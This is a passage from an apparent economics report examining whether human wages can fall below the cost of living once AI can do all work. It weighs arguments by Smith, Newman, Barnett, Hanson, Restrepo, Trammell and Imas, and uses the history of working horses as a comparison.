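The two then debated this by email, and Newman published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked Smith to imagine a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth, and asked why the overlord would spend anything on feeding and housing slow human workers when the same resources could go into more chip factories. Farm robots could clear land for a factory, farmland could hold solar panels, and the materials for houses could go into robots. Smith's doctor keeps her job because the machine's time is more valuable elsewhere. Newman argued that, at least from the overlord's point of view, her food and electricity are also more valuable elsewhere.

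Smith compared the case to a classroom example in which one person owns all the world's resources and everybody else starves. But Newman's argument doesn't depend on there being a single owner. If solar panels earn more per acre than wheat, ordinary landowners have the same incentive to switch, and people without land have to pay more for bread.

Smith's answers weakened his case considerably. Newman asked whether the overriding aim in the long run would be to get better at turning energy into computing power. Smith said he didn't know and that it depended on the technology. He also agreed with Newman that companies priced out of the newest kind of chip factory could keep building the previous kind, which removes most of the support that Rock's Law gave his case.

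By the end of March 2024 they had agreed on a joint position. If some natural limit stops people from putting ever more resources into AI, comparative advantage applies and there should be plenty of work. Governments could impose a similar limit by capping the energy that data centres use. Or they could share out the wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources, so that people would not need jobs. Otherwise, a potentially large part of the population would become destitute. Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills completely, since any skill that only people had would keep them valuable.

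They did not agree on how likely the natural limit is. Newman told Smith he did not expect a serious limit in practice. They also did not settle how well the work would pay, since there could be "plenty of work" at 40 cents an hour.

### The 2026 version

In the introduction to the repost, Smith complains that most people thought he was promising good jobs no matter how capable AI became. He restates his thesis, saying that people may keep plentiful, well-paid work if something limits the total amount of AI without also limiting people. He names two such limits, a shortage of computing power and restrictions on the land and energy that data centres can use. The 2024 text included these qualifications, but only in its second half, after a more optimistic headline and opening.

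With this change of emphasis, Smith has turned a post that argued for calm into a case for laws that keep AI from taking too much of the land and energy people need, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. He goes further in his May 2026 newsletter, *AI's big messaging pivot*, writing that if AI becomes better at every task, the value of people's comparative advantage "goes down and down" as data centres compete with them for land, food and energy. That is difficult to reconcile with his earlier assurance that no amount of AI could overwhelm comparative advantage, unless he meant only that the advantage would exist.

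By August 2026 Smith was openly asking how well people would be paid. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, he says the real danger is that people become too expensive to sustain, as horses did when motor vehicles arrived. He suggests either redistributing income from AI or reserving enough natural resources for human use. But he opposes halting data-centre construction now. New York suspended it in July and Texas followed, and Smith fears that wider bans would cut off the main source of American growth, and that people would lose jobs and retirement savings.

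A cap on data centres' energy use would do more for the cost of living than for wages. It would leave electricity for homes and farms, just as a cap on their land use would leave fields for crops. But neither cap would keep the amount of machine time from growing. If chips became ten times as efficient, data centres could do ten times as much work with the same energy, and the price of machine time could keep falling. People's pay could fall with it, even if bread stayed cheap. To hold up wages in the way Smith first described, a government would have to limit computing power.

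## The case that wages can fall below the cost of living

A job that pays 40 cents an hour is consistent with everything Ricardo proved, even if the wage does not cover upkeep, the cost of keeping someone alive and able to work. Some economists and writers on AI think people's wages may well fall below upkeep after AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do every kind of paid work).

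Charles Dillon makes this point against economists who answer worries about AI by citing comparative advantage. In the discussion of Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), he points out that even without competition from AI, about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished and a billion cannot afford a healthy diet. He adds that some people with cognitive disabilities in rich countries could find work only at well below the minimum wage. Dillon argues that everybody would be in the same position as these workers next to a sufficiently capable AI. He thinks that optimists who cite comparative advantage are really relying on AI not becoming capable and cheap enough to have this effect.

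Dillon is right about the theorem but wrong to treat comparative advantage as irrelevant. The amount people can charge can depend greatly on how uneven the machine's speed-up is.

### The most an employer will pay

An employer who can rent a machine has no reason to pay a person more than the machine would cost for the same work. Suppose that machine time rents for *r* an hour, and that in some task a person makes *h* units an hour and a machine makes *m*. The machine needs *h/m* of an hour to match the person's hour, at a cost of *r* × *h/m*. That cost is the wage ceiling for the task. A person who can choose will look for the task with the highest ceiling, so

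wage ceiling = r × (highest h/m of any task) = r ÷ (lowest speed-up).

In the earlier example, the uneven machine makes two care visits an hour and a person makes one. If machine time rents for $40 an hour, a machine visit costs $20, so the person can charge at most $20 per visit.

| | Ceiling at a rent of $40 an hour | Ceiling at a rent of $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven machine (1,000 times as fast at analysis, twice as fast at visits) | $20 | $1 |
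| Uniform machine (1,000 times as fast at both) | 4 cents | 0.2 cents |

As with Smith's doctor, the person's comparative advantage is the same at both rents, and the ceiling falls only because machine time has become cheaper. If upkeep comes to $3 for every hour worked, a person can live on care visits as long as machine time rents for at least $6 an hour. Beside the uniform machine, the rent would have to be $3,000. (Wages approach a similar limit in Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, though Restrepo reaches a milder result.)

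Pay can be lower than the ceiling. If there are more people than visits to make, some have to take work that the machine does, say, ten times as fast. They can earn no more than $4 an hour there, so they will offer to make visits for little more than that. Pay can also be higher than the ceiling if customers insist on a human or the law requires one.

A dollar an hour might still be a decent wage if machines made everything cheap, but machines cannot make land. Suppose a loaf of bread takes three minutes of machine time and 50 cents' worth of land. When machine time rents for $40 an hour, the loaf costs $2.50, and the $20 earned from an hour of care visits buys eight. When machine time rents for $2 an hour, the loaf costs 60 cents, but the same hour of visits earns $1 and buys fewer than two. If bread needed no land, the hour's pay would buy ten loaves in either case. Cheap machine time therefore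 makes people poorer only to the extent that they need things machine time cannot make. If the owners of machines also wanted the land and bid its cost up to $2 a loaf, the $1 would buy less than half a loaf.

### Barnett's argument

In a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett gives reasons to expect wages to fall below the cost of living. He supposes that AGI can replace human workers in every task, including physical work and any new jobs that people invent. Under that assumption, adding AI to the economy has the same effect on wages as adding workers.

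Barnett starts from an equation that economists often use for total output, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b.

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital, meaning equipment and buildings. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

Because *a* is less than one, the wage falls as labour grows, unless technology or capital grows too. If *a* is 0.7 and everything else stays fixed, ten times as much labour produces five times as much output, and the wage halves. If AI supplies all the extra labour, people's share of income drops from 70 per cent to 7. Doubling productivity would restore the old wage, but the next tenfold increase in labour would require another doubling.

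Barnett says himself that other things would not stay fixed, since AI could build factories and do research. But he thinks wages could still crash for a time if AI multiplied faster than the equipment it works with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take an enormous amount of planning and permitting.

Once capital has caught up, the outcome depends on inputs that nobody can produce more of, such as land. Copying the whole Earth, with all its people, machines and fields, would double output and leave wages unchanged, but investment cannot double the land. Barnett therefore adds land to the equation as a fixed input with its own exponent, *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* sum to one. Multiplying labour and capital by ten on the same land now gives less than ten times the output, and the wage falls.

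The fall may be small. If *c* is 0.1, the wage drops by only about a fifth, and a productivity gain of 26 per cent makes up for it. So Barnett finds it plausible that innovation will keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but he is pessimistic about what happens when innovation runs out. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation must therefore slow down at some point, and if AI keeps multiplying after that, wages fall.

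In the farming economies before the Industrial Revolution, hunger kept wages from staying below the cost of living. When wages fell that low, workers died, labour became scarce, and wages recovered. An AI's upkeep is hardware and energy. If a machine can do a person's work using less land and energy than the person needs to stay alive, wages can settle below the human cost of living without causing a labour shortage.

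Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. He allows for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a period in which nobody trusts AI to manage or govern. The figures are guesses, and the argument about physical limits gives them little support. It explains why wages should fall eventually, but Barnett believes we are still far from those limits, and the equations give no reason to expect the fall by 2125 rather than by 3000. The 2045 estimate is presumably based more on the shortage of factories and railways.

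### Ricardo and Hanson on machines that replace workers

Ricardo himself came to have a similar worry. In 1821 he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of the *Principles*, the book that contains his argument for trade. He had believed that labour-saving machines benefited everyone, and that the only drawback was the trouble of moving to new jobs. He now thought they were "often very injurious" to workers.

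Ricardo imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 and has £5,500 left for wages, enough for about 42 per cent of his former workforce. If the machine keeps his profit at £2,000, he is no worse off, even though the country now produces half as many necessities.

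Barnett's workers lose out for a different reason, since total output rises in his model. Ricardo's chapter has a closer parallel to AI. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food for fifty of them would yield more if he fed it to horses. He replaces the fifty men with horses, and the men are worse off unless his extra income pays for employing them elsewhere. The men and the horses live on the same produce, and the farmer gives it to whichever brings in more.

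Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but real machines arrive gradually, and owners mostly pay for them out of new savings. Cheaper goods would let owners save more, and in time the larger capital would employ as many people as before. A country that rejected machinery would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ none of that country's workers.

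Robin Hanson's later paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which machines raise wages for a long time and then lower them. In the model, each job makes the others more valuable, so a computer that does the accounts well makes a good salesman worth more. As computers get cheaper, they take over jobs one after another, starting with those where people's advantage over computers is smallest. While computers do only a few jobs, human wages grow with the economy.

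The wage in this model equals what an hour of computer time adds to output, multiplied by people's advantage over computers in the job that computers are about to take. This is the wage ceiling again, applied to that job. When few jobs are left for people to move to, their advantage stops growing, and wages fall almost as fast as computer prices. Hanson assumed that those prices halve every two years. At that pace, a wage of $20 would fall to $1 in less than nine years.

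The change could also come quickly. If people's advantage is three times as great three quarters of the way along the line of jobs as it is one quarter of the way along, and output per person grows rapidly, machines could go from doing 25 per cent of jobs to 75 per cent in four years. Once machines can replace people generally, the economy in Hanson's numerical example grows by 45 per cent a year instead of 4.3 per cent. Wages avoid the fall only if people's advantage in the last jobs is unlimited, or if customers keep paying for services that only a human can provide.

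### The working horse

Horses have already gone through a rise and fall like the one in Hanson's model. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts how the economist Wassily Leontief used their decline to warn about the future of human workers, and shows that their rise is just as instructive. A horse could tow fifty times as much on a canal as it could pull on a road, but demand for horses held up because people shipped so much more. Railways ruined the long-distance coaches. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

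The engine that replaced horses was small enough for a cart or a plough. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Clark says there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept working, but that it "did not pay for their feed". *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak number of horses and mules on American farms at 26.7 million, in 1918. By 1960 there were fewer than three million.

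*Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains with a calculation why comparative advantage did not keep horses employed. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul a ton five miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul a ton fifty miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. When it ploughs an acre, it frees the tractor to haul a ton ten more miles. If hauling earns 10 cents a mile for each ton, the horse is worth $1 a day to the farmer. If it costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer does better without it.

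Cheaper feed did not keep horses in work. As the horses disappeared, so did most of the demand for their feed. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the cropland that fed American horses and mules shrank from about 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. When a reader asked why this wasn't enough, the essay's author suggested that a horse also needs shelter, a vet and the farmer's own time, none of which the tractor made cheaper. Official estimates support this explanation. By 1944, American farmers were spending 760 million fewer hours a year looking after draft animals than they had around 1920.

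Horses remained relatively good at some farm work almost until farmers stopped using them. Early petrol tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops until a new model went on sale in 1924. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that horses still pulled the planters on about 12 per cent of the acreage that American farmers sowed with corn and cotton planters in 1956. But two thirds of the farms that used horses or mules that year did so on fewer than ten days. In 1940, 6 per cent of the horses and mules that left farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. In most years of the 1950s the share was between 40 and 50 per cent, and most of the slaughtered animals became pet food.

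The comparison between horses and people fails in several ways, most importantly because horses were property. A farmer who stopped making money from horses stopped breeding them. People whose wages do not cover their living costs may still have savings, relatives, a pension or a vote. Unlike horses, they can also own machines and shares in the companies that make them.

People are customers as well. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *You are not a horse* (2026) that when machines make one thing cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, and that in the past much of this money has gone to services such as health care, which employ many workers. Human labour would become worthless only if none of the products people bought with the savings involved human work. In his example, AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy and labour accounts for at least 30 per cent of the cost of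 the rest, so workers still receive at least 4.5 per cent of all income.

That is a reply to people who expect wages of zero, but Barnett's threshold is higher. If workers now receive about 60 per cent of income, the economy would have to grow thirteenfold before a 4.5 per cent share matched what they earn today. Albrecht also assumes that machines cannot do the remaining 15 per cent for less. Where they can, the wage ceiling also applies to nurses and therapists.

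### Tabarrok's replies

Maxwell Tabarrok made the fullest case against Barnett in two posts in early 2025. In January he argued from history. Machines now do almost all the tasks that people did in 1800, yet he finds that workers have received 50 to 60 per cent of income for at least two centuries. He gives four reasons why automation has not pushed workers out. It makes people richer, so they buy more of everything, including things that take a lot of labour to produce. It encourages investment in equipment that makes the remaining workers more productive. Some of it replaces older machines, as the tractor replaced the horse-drawn plough, which raises incomes without displacing labour. It also creates new tasks, partly because anyone who can invent a use for idle workers has an opportunity to employ them.

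He also argued that something like AGI has already happened. Over three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport brought ordinary workers into competition with many millions of more able people, and the ordinary workers' incomes rose. But as a commenter replied in the discussion of *what about the horses* on the forum LessWrong, producing a new human worker takes about twenty years and some $300,000, while starting a new AI takes perhaps twenty minutes. Investment could keep pace with a growing population much more easily than with AIs that multiply that quickly.

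Tabarrok's second post, *What About The Horses?* (2025), revises his account of that history. He had credited comparative advantage for the rise in incomes, but now says incomes rose mostly because technology and capital grew faster than the labour force. His main objection to Barnett is that AI and people are not perfect substitutes. If they were, an AI that does the work of ten programmers would also do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. This report calls that a uniform speed-up, and Tabarrok is surely right that the real one will be uneven. Economists estimate that even workers with and without a college degree are far from interchangeable. Tabarrok thinks engines were much closer to perfect substitutes for horses, since they were about equally superior at everything, although the weeding and planting suggest that their advantage was also uneven for decades.

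When AI speeds up some tasks more than others, adding more AI makes an hour of human work more productive, because each person can free machines for the tasks machines do best. Tabarrok concedes that this does not guarantee higher wages, since the price of what people make could fall faster than their productivity rises. In the care-visit example, the wage ceiling falls to $1 an hour even though the machine is far from a perfect substitute for a person.

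He therefore relies on two further differences between people and horses. People can use new technology, such as tractors, that horses cannot. People also own the AI, so they will spend the proceeds on things they like, many of which other people can make. He expects much of the money to go to whatever is hardest to automate, just as people who save time with Google spend their income on restaurants and health care.

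Neither difference removes the wage ceiling. A better tool raises the ceiling only if it helps people more than it helps machines. The tractor raised it because it needed a human driver, so a tractor that an AI can drive equally well does not. The ceiling also limits how far spending by rich owners can raise wages, as with Smith's $300 haircut, unless that spending also raises the rent of machine time or the owners refuse to have a machine do the work.

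Tabarrok names two developments that would defeat his argument. One is slow progress in machine intelligence combined with rapid progress in robots, which would make machines more like people without making the world much richer. The other is a new kind of product that only AI can make and that absorbs most of what people spend, such as status goods in a virtual world. He considers both unlikely. The first is a less advanced future than most forecasters expect. On his account, a moderately clever robot that can do what people do threatens wages more than a superhuman mind that cannot do simple physical tasks. The ceiling formula gives the same result, since it depends on the task where the machine is least superior.

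### When full automation lowers wages

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell tries to identify which assumptions make wages rise and which make them fall. Trammell observes that almost any model predicts much higher output and a much lower labour share, the fraction of income that goes to wages. Wages depend on both, so they can move either way.

One of his examples has machines that can produce everything by themselves but still work slightly better alongside people:

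Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))².

*AK* is the amount of capital adjusted for quality, and *BL* is labour adjusted in the same way. If *B* and *L* stay at 1 while *AK* grows from 1 to 10,000, output rises from 4 to 10,201 and the wage from 2 to 101, but the labour share falls from 50 to 1 per cent. Someone can therefore accept, as Trammell does in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), that the labour share tends towards zero in every standard model when automation is advanced enough, and still expect wages to rise.

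If machines are perfect substitutes for people, so that *Y* = *AK* + *BL*, the wage stays at *B* however many machines there are. It falls if, in addition, doubling all the labour and capital less than doubles output, because each worker or robot then has less land and other natural resources to work with. Economists call this decreasing returns to scale. Trammell's results for the wage are these:

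| When labour and capital both double, output | Machines are close but imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | could go either way | falls |
| doubles | rises | could go either way |
| more than doubles | rises | rises |

Trammell thinks people forget about returns to scale when they ask why anyone would hire them at a decent wage if a robot can do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do a day's valuable work and nothing crowds the robots, a kilowatt-hour will be expensive. Noah Smith's argument about scarce computing power has the same form. Trammell adds that natural resources receive a fairly small share of income today, so the crowding should be weak as long as the economy is not too different from today's. This is a good reason to doubt that wages will collapse soon because of land, but it has less force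 against Barnett's forecast for a world that AI has filled up.

According to Trammell, economists make their own mistake when they treat all capital as one thing. Some equipment helps people work and some works without them, and investors can move their money from one to the other. In another of his models, output comes partly from machines alone and partly from people using tools. As the machines improve, investors put less into tools until the few that remain earn as high a return as the machines. If tools account for a third of the income in the human part of the economy, a tenfold improvement in the machines leaves people with about 3 per cent of their former tools and 32 per cent of their former wage. This extends Newman's delivery van example to a whole economy, and it doesn't require a shortage of land.

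Technology that helps people can offset the loss. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* presents a similar model in its comments, in which wages hold steady if human-assisted production improves a third as fast as automated production. If automated production improved by 10 per cent a year, human-assisted production would have to improve by more than 3 per cent, and the author fears that it might continue to improve by 1 or 2 per cent.

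Trammell does not say which conditions he expects to hold. Barnett commented that they had reached almost the same conditions for falling wages, and Trammell replied that he might be the more pessimistic because of capital moving away from people's tools. They agree on a considerable amount, even though their posts leave readers with opposite impressions. The remaining dispute is over how quickly the tools that help people will improve and how soon land or energy will run short.

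### Living as owners

Low wages need not make people poor if they have other income. In Hanson's growth model, the average person's income can rise rapidly while wages fall below the cost of living, if people keep a constant fraction of the capital. As the economist Bryan Caplan restates Hanson's view in *What the Future Holds*, wages fall to subsistence for people and robots alike, but people also own land, capital and great numbers of robots, and live well on the returns. Barnett is also broadly optimistic about people's welfare, and expects dividends, government benefits and charity to replace wages.

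Hanson's condition applies to people as a group, and his model does not show how someone who owns only the ability to work would make a living. If one person in ten holds all the capital and output grows tenfold, average income can rise sharply while the other nine have nothing to live on. Trammell hopes that even small investments will grow large enough, or that governments will redistribute more than they do now. Governments limit redistribution today partly because high taxes can discourage productive people from working, a problem that would not apply to robots. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel go further, arguing that a progressive global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

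Even people who start with all the capital might not keep it. The blogger Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned nearly everything of value, controlled politics and lived on rents. He does not expect humanity to keep such a position by default in a competitive AI economy, even if the law protects property and there is no violence.

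Small owners would have trouble much sooner. In Hanson's example, the economy doubles every 18 months, so $5,000 in shares that grew at the same rate would be worth $320,000 after nine years. But someone who lost their wages at the start would need to sell the shares within the first few months to buy food.

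## The case that people keep the work that growth does not need

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo starts from nearly the same premise as Barnett but reaches a gentler conclusion. In his model, machines can do every kind of work, but people go on working and on average earn at least as much as they would without the machines. They do lose their importance, since the economy would keep growing if they all stopped working.

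### Bottlenecks and everything else

Restrepo defines AGI by the computing power a job requires. For each kind of work, let *α* be the computing power needed to do as much as one person does. While nobody knows how to make a machine do the job, *α* is infinite. AGI has arrived when *α* is finite for every kind of work. The amount of each kind that gets done is then

work done = L + Q/α,

where *L* is the number of people doing it and *Q* is the computing power its owners assign to it. For physical work, *Q* also includes the energy the machines use. Restrepo assumes that the total supply of computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end.

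A finite *α* can still be enormous. Restrepo asks people who think no machine can supply a therapist's human touch to imagine a system that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. Running it might cost far too much to be practical, but *α* would then be high but still finite. He also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor because it lacked the human touch.

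He then separates work that growth depends on from work that it doesn't. Work is a bottleneck if total output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work or its price also grows without limit. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, science and policing. All other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. He suggests that this includes arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics. The lists are only illustrations, and putting policing and judging in different categories seems a little odd.

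In the long run, machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that machines make only bread and people make only wine. As computing power grows, machines make more bread, but the amount of wine stays the same. If wine is a bottleneck, its price rises until making it with machines is also profitable, however much computing power that takes. If wine is supplementary, its price may never rise that far, and people may remain the only ones making it.

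Restrepo argues that this doesn't breach Ricardo's rule of specialisation, because Ricardo's example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. A country much larger than the other may make both goods, and its costs then set the prices. People can specialise in wine, but they have to sell it for what it costs machines to make.

### What people earn

Once machines share in all the bottleneck work, an extra worker is worth exactly as much as some extra computing power. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

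Y = A × (Q + H).

Here *Q* is all the computing power there is, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace everybody, and *A* is what one more unit of computing power adds to output. In Barnett's equation labour and capital are multiplied together, so more capital makes workers more valuable. Here people and computing power are simply added, and more computing power does nothing for wages. A worker earns

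wage = A × (highest α of any work the person can do).

This is the wage ceiling in different notation. *A* is the rent of machine time, and *α* is the machine time that an hour of the person's work saves. In Restrepo's long run, people who do the same task as machines earn the full ceiling, because employers would compete to hire them at any lower wage.

People whose work hasn't been automated earn less than the ceiling. Suppose it would take $20 of computing power to replace an hour of a potter's work, and there are so many potters that another hour's worth of pots sells for $12. Nobody will spend $20 to make $12 worth of pots, so the potters keep their trade, at $12 an hour. If half of them retired and the price rose past $20, machines would start making pots too. This is a problem for the common advice to look for a job that AI isn't doing, because in Restrepo's model people keep a job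 that machines could do only when it pays too little to be worth automating.

Even so, he finds that average wages cannot fall below what they were before AGI. Suppose the average worker used to produce $50,000 worth of goods a year and would earn only $40,000 afterwards. Somebody could take a representative group of workers to a place without AI, organise production in the old way, and get $50,000 worth of goods from each of them. The rest of the economy would lose only the $40,000 that each had been adding. Employers would compete for the difference and bid the average wage up to at least $50,000. The result covers only the average, so particular workers can still lose a great deal.

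Machines can make everything these workers buy, so cheaper machine time does not ruin them. They are in the same position as the care worker whose bread needed no land. Better programs need not hurt these workers either. If every task needs half as much computing power, *α* halves but each unit of computing power produces twice as much, so the wage stays the same. The wage can fall if most of the improvement comes in the tasks that people do best.

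### Why nobody would miss them

A steady wage is a shrinking share of a growing economy. Suppose that it would take 100 units of computing power to replace everybody, and that the world starts with 100 units. If nothing changes except the supply of computing power, then:

| Computing power | Total output (A = 1) | Average wage | Labour share | Loss of output if half the workforce quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
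| 100 | 200 | unchanged | 50% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | unchanged | 9% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | unchanged | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 100,100 | unchanged | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Wages never fall in the table. By the last row, though, output would fall by only 0.05% if half the workforce left.

To suggest how far this could go, Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, that the world's computers together can do about 10^21, and that they might one day reach 10^54. By these estimates, eight billion brains perform at least 80,000 times as many operations as all of today's computers, but would perform a negligible fraction of 10^54. But operations in a brain are a poor guide to *α*. A pocket calculator does long division with a tiny fraction of the operations a brain uses, so the labour share could collapse long before the world's computers matched human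 brains in operations per second.

Wages stay flat in the model only because it leaves out invention. In a second version, AI also does scientific research, and better technology multiplies whatever people and machines produce. If technology improves in proportion to computing power, ten times as much computing power means a hundred times the output and ten times the wage. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, even as workers get much richer.

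How people would fare during the change depends on what is holding automation back. If computing power is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout, although wages in a particular occupation may fall for a while. If computing power is plentiful but no program can do a task yet, machines take over that task as soon as somebody writes one. Until then, the only people who can do a bottleneck task may earn a large premium. When the last task they were needed for is automated, their pay drops at once to the cost of the computing power that replaces them.

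Press coverage made the paper sound more definite than it is. In the Fortune article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Restrepo as arguing that most human work will escape automation. The paper calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. Restrepo comes closer to the headline in *We Wont Be Missed*, his slides on the paper, where he writes that most jobs may remain unchanged, but only if they turn out to be supplementary. Lichtenberg also describes the cap on wages as low in the long run. It is low compared with output, but by Restrepo's estimate the average wage is higher than before AGI. The article also gives 10^18 operations a second as the combined power of all human brains, when that is the paper's upper estimate for one brain. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because the figure for computers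 is 10^54.

### The field outside the zone

Restrepo says his result that the average wage stays above its old level depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce inputs. But the workers who leave for the zone without AI also need fields and fuel. If the owners of machines would pay more for those fields than the workers can earn from them, setting up the zone is no longer profitable, and the average wage can fall below its old level. This assumption about scarce inputs is the main difference between his result and Barnett's bleaker one, in which the fixed supply of land lowers wages.

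He offers two replies. The first is that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and even of land, which should limit the damage. The second is that even if it did not, the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". The second reply works for landowners, but a tenant who owns nothing but the ability to work could see wages fall and rent go up even as the combined income rises.

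Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same point in *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo. They note that materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth whatever AI can do. To get Restrepo's results, machines would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also note that he takes the growth of computing power for granted, although chips are improving more slowly than they used to.

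Thompson and colleagues are "much less assured" that workers will gain, partly because Restrepo's model compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing power. Today's workers already use computers, and many earn more because computers do the routine parts of their jobs. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that wages fall when automation takes over the most expert parts instead. A translator could therefore earn more after AGI than in a world without computers, but less than now. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work adds to output, which the model rules out by assuming competitive markets.

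Another of their objections works in people's favour. It is hard to imagine any amount of computing power replacing an athlete, because people watch sport for human struggle and achievement. They still watch sprinters, even though cars are faster. For work like this, *α* stays infinite even after AGI, so the wage-ceiling formula puts no limit on wages.

### Work that buyers want from a person

In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls the goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them the "relational sector". He includes performers and craftsmen, as well as nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and waiters. In his account, a patient might still want a human nurse even if a machine could do everything the nurse does.

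Imas expects the relational sector to grow as AI makes people richer, much as services grew when farming became efficient. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Food became cheap, and people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites research, co-written by Lashkari, that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. Rich households already spend a larger share of their money in the relational sector. The top fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

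His opening example is Starbucks, which has had the technology to make coffee with far fewer people for years. It automated more of the work, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. The example is suggestive, but it doesn't show exactly what customers missed. They may have wanted a person, or just comfortable chairs and a ceramic cup, which the company's chief executive also credits.

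Imas thinks workers' share of income may well shrink, but not to zero, whereas in Restrepo's account it falls to zero. They disagree about whether enough computing power can always substitute for a person. If it can, even a nurse's pay has a ceiling. Otherwise, a nurse's pay need not fall however cheap machines become.

Trammell shows in his essay for Forethought how powerful even a mild preference for people could be. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

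10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where *K* is the quantity of things that machines make and *L* is the quantity of human services, say concerts. Machine-made things can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and concerts only 1, so this is no lover of the human touch. But each extra machine-made thing adds less than the one before, and there are soon a great many of them. If *L* stays at 1 while *K* grows from 1 to 5 to 10, the share of spending that goes to human services rises from 9 to 52 to 99 per cent. Someone with a warehouse full of cars and clothes would rather have one concert ticket than a second warehouse.

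### Why Trammell expects the share to fall anyway

Trammell then argues against this case. The formula treats machine-made things as one product that people get tired of, but machines can make new products. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would then spend everything on singers. Today, according to Forethought, the share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero. People got cars and smartphones instead, which no quantity of horses could replace. AI could invent such products much faster than people did.

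Trammell and Imas disagree most about what the spending of today's rich implies about the future. Imas infers from billionaires' purchases of handmade clothes and art by named artists that everyone will buy such things when everyone is rich. Trammell replied in the comments on Imas's essay that the rich have spent more on them than the poor since the Dark Ages. Ordinary people have become hundreds of times richer since then without buying them on anything like the same scale. Imas answers that factories offered cheap shirts to people who were still too poor to care who made them, and that tastes will change once the basics cost almost nothing.

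Trammell has the stronger argument about performers and craftsmen. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6 per cent of national income. But most of Imas's relational sector is care, teaching and hospitality, which together employ nearly 50 million Americans, and the historical evidence doesn't settle the disagreement there. No machine has ever been able to do a nurse's job, so nobody knows how many patients have been paying for a human being rather than just for somebody who could do the work.

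The customers here are human too, and they set the pace, as in the care visit. Unlike a human analyst, a human companion is therefore no slower than the customer needs.

The same fact puts people in a new kind of competition with machines, because customers have limited waking hours and can't spend the same hour on both. Trammell argues that as machine-made experiences improve, people may stop wanting human ones even at a price of zero. He thinks that rich passengers who prefer a driverless Waymo would not take an Uber with a human driver even if it were free. One of his readers objected that this is a poor comparison, since a ride is still a ride without the driver, whereas some human services would not exist without the human. Both are probably right about their own examples. A passenger wants to get somewhere, while a man who asks a friend to sit with him in hospital wants that particular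 friend.

### What buyers do when they have to pay

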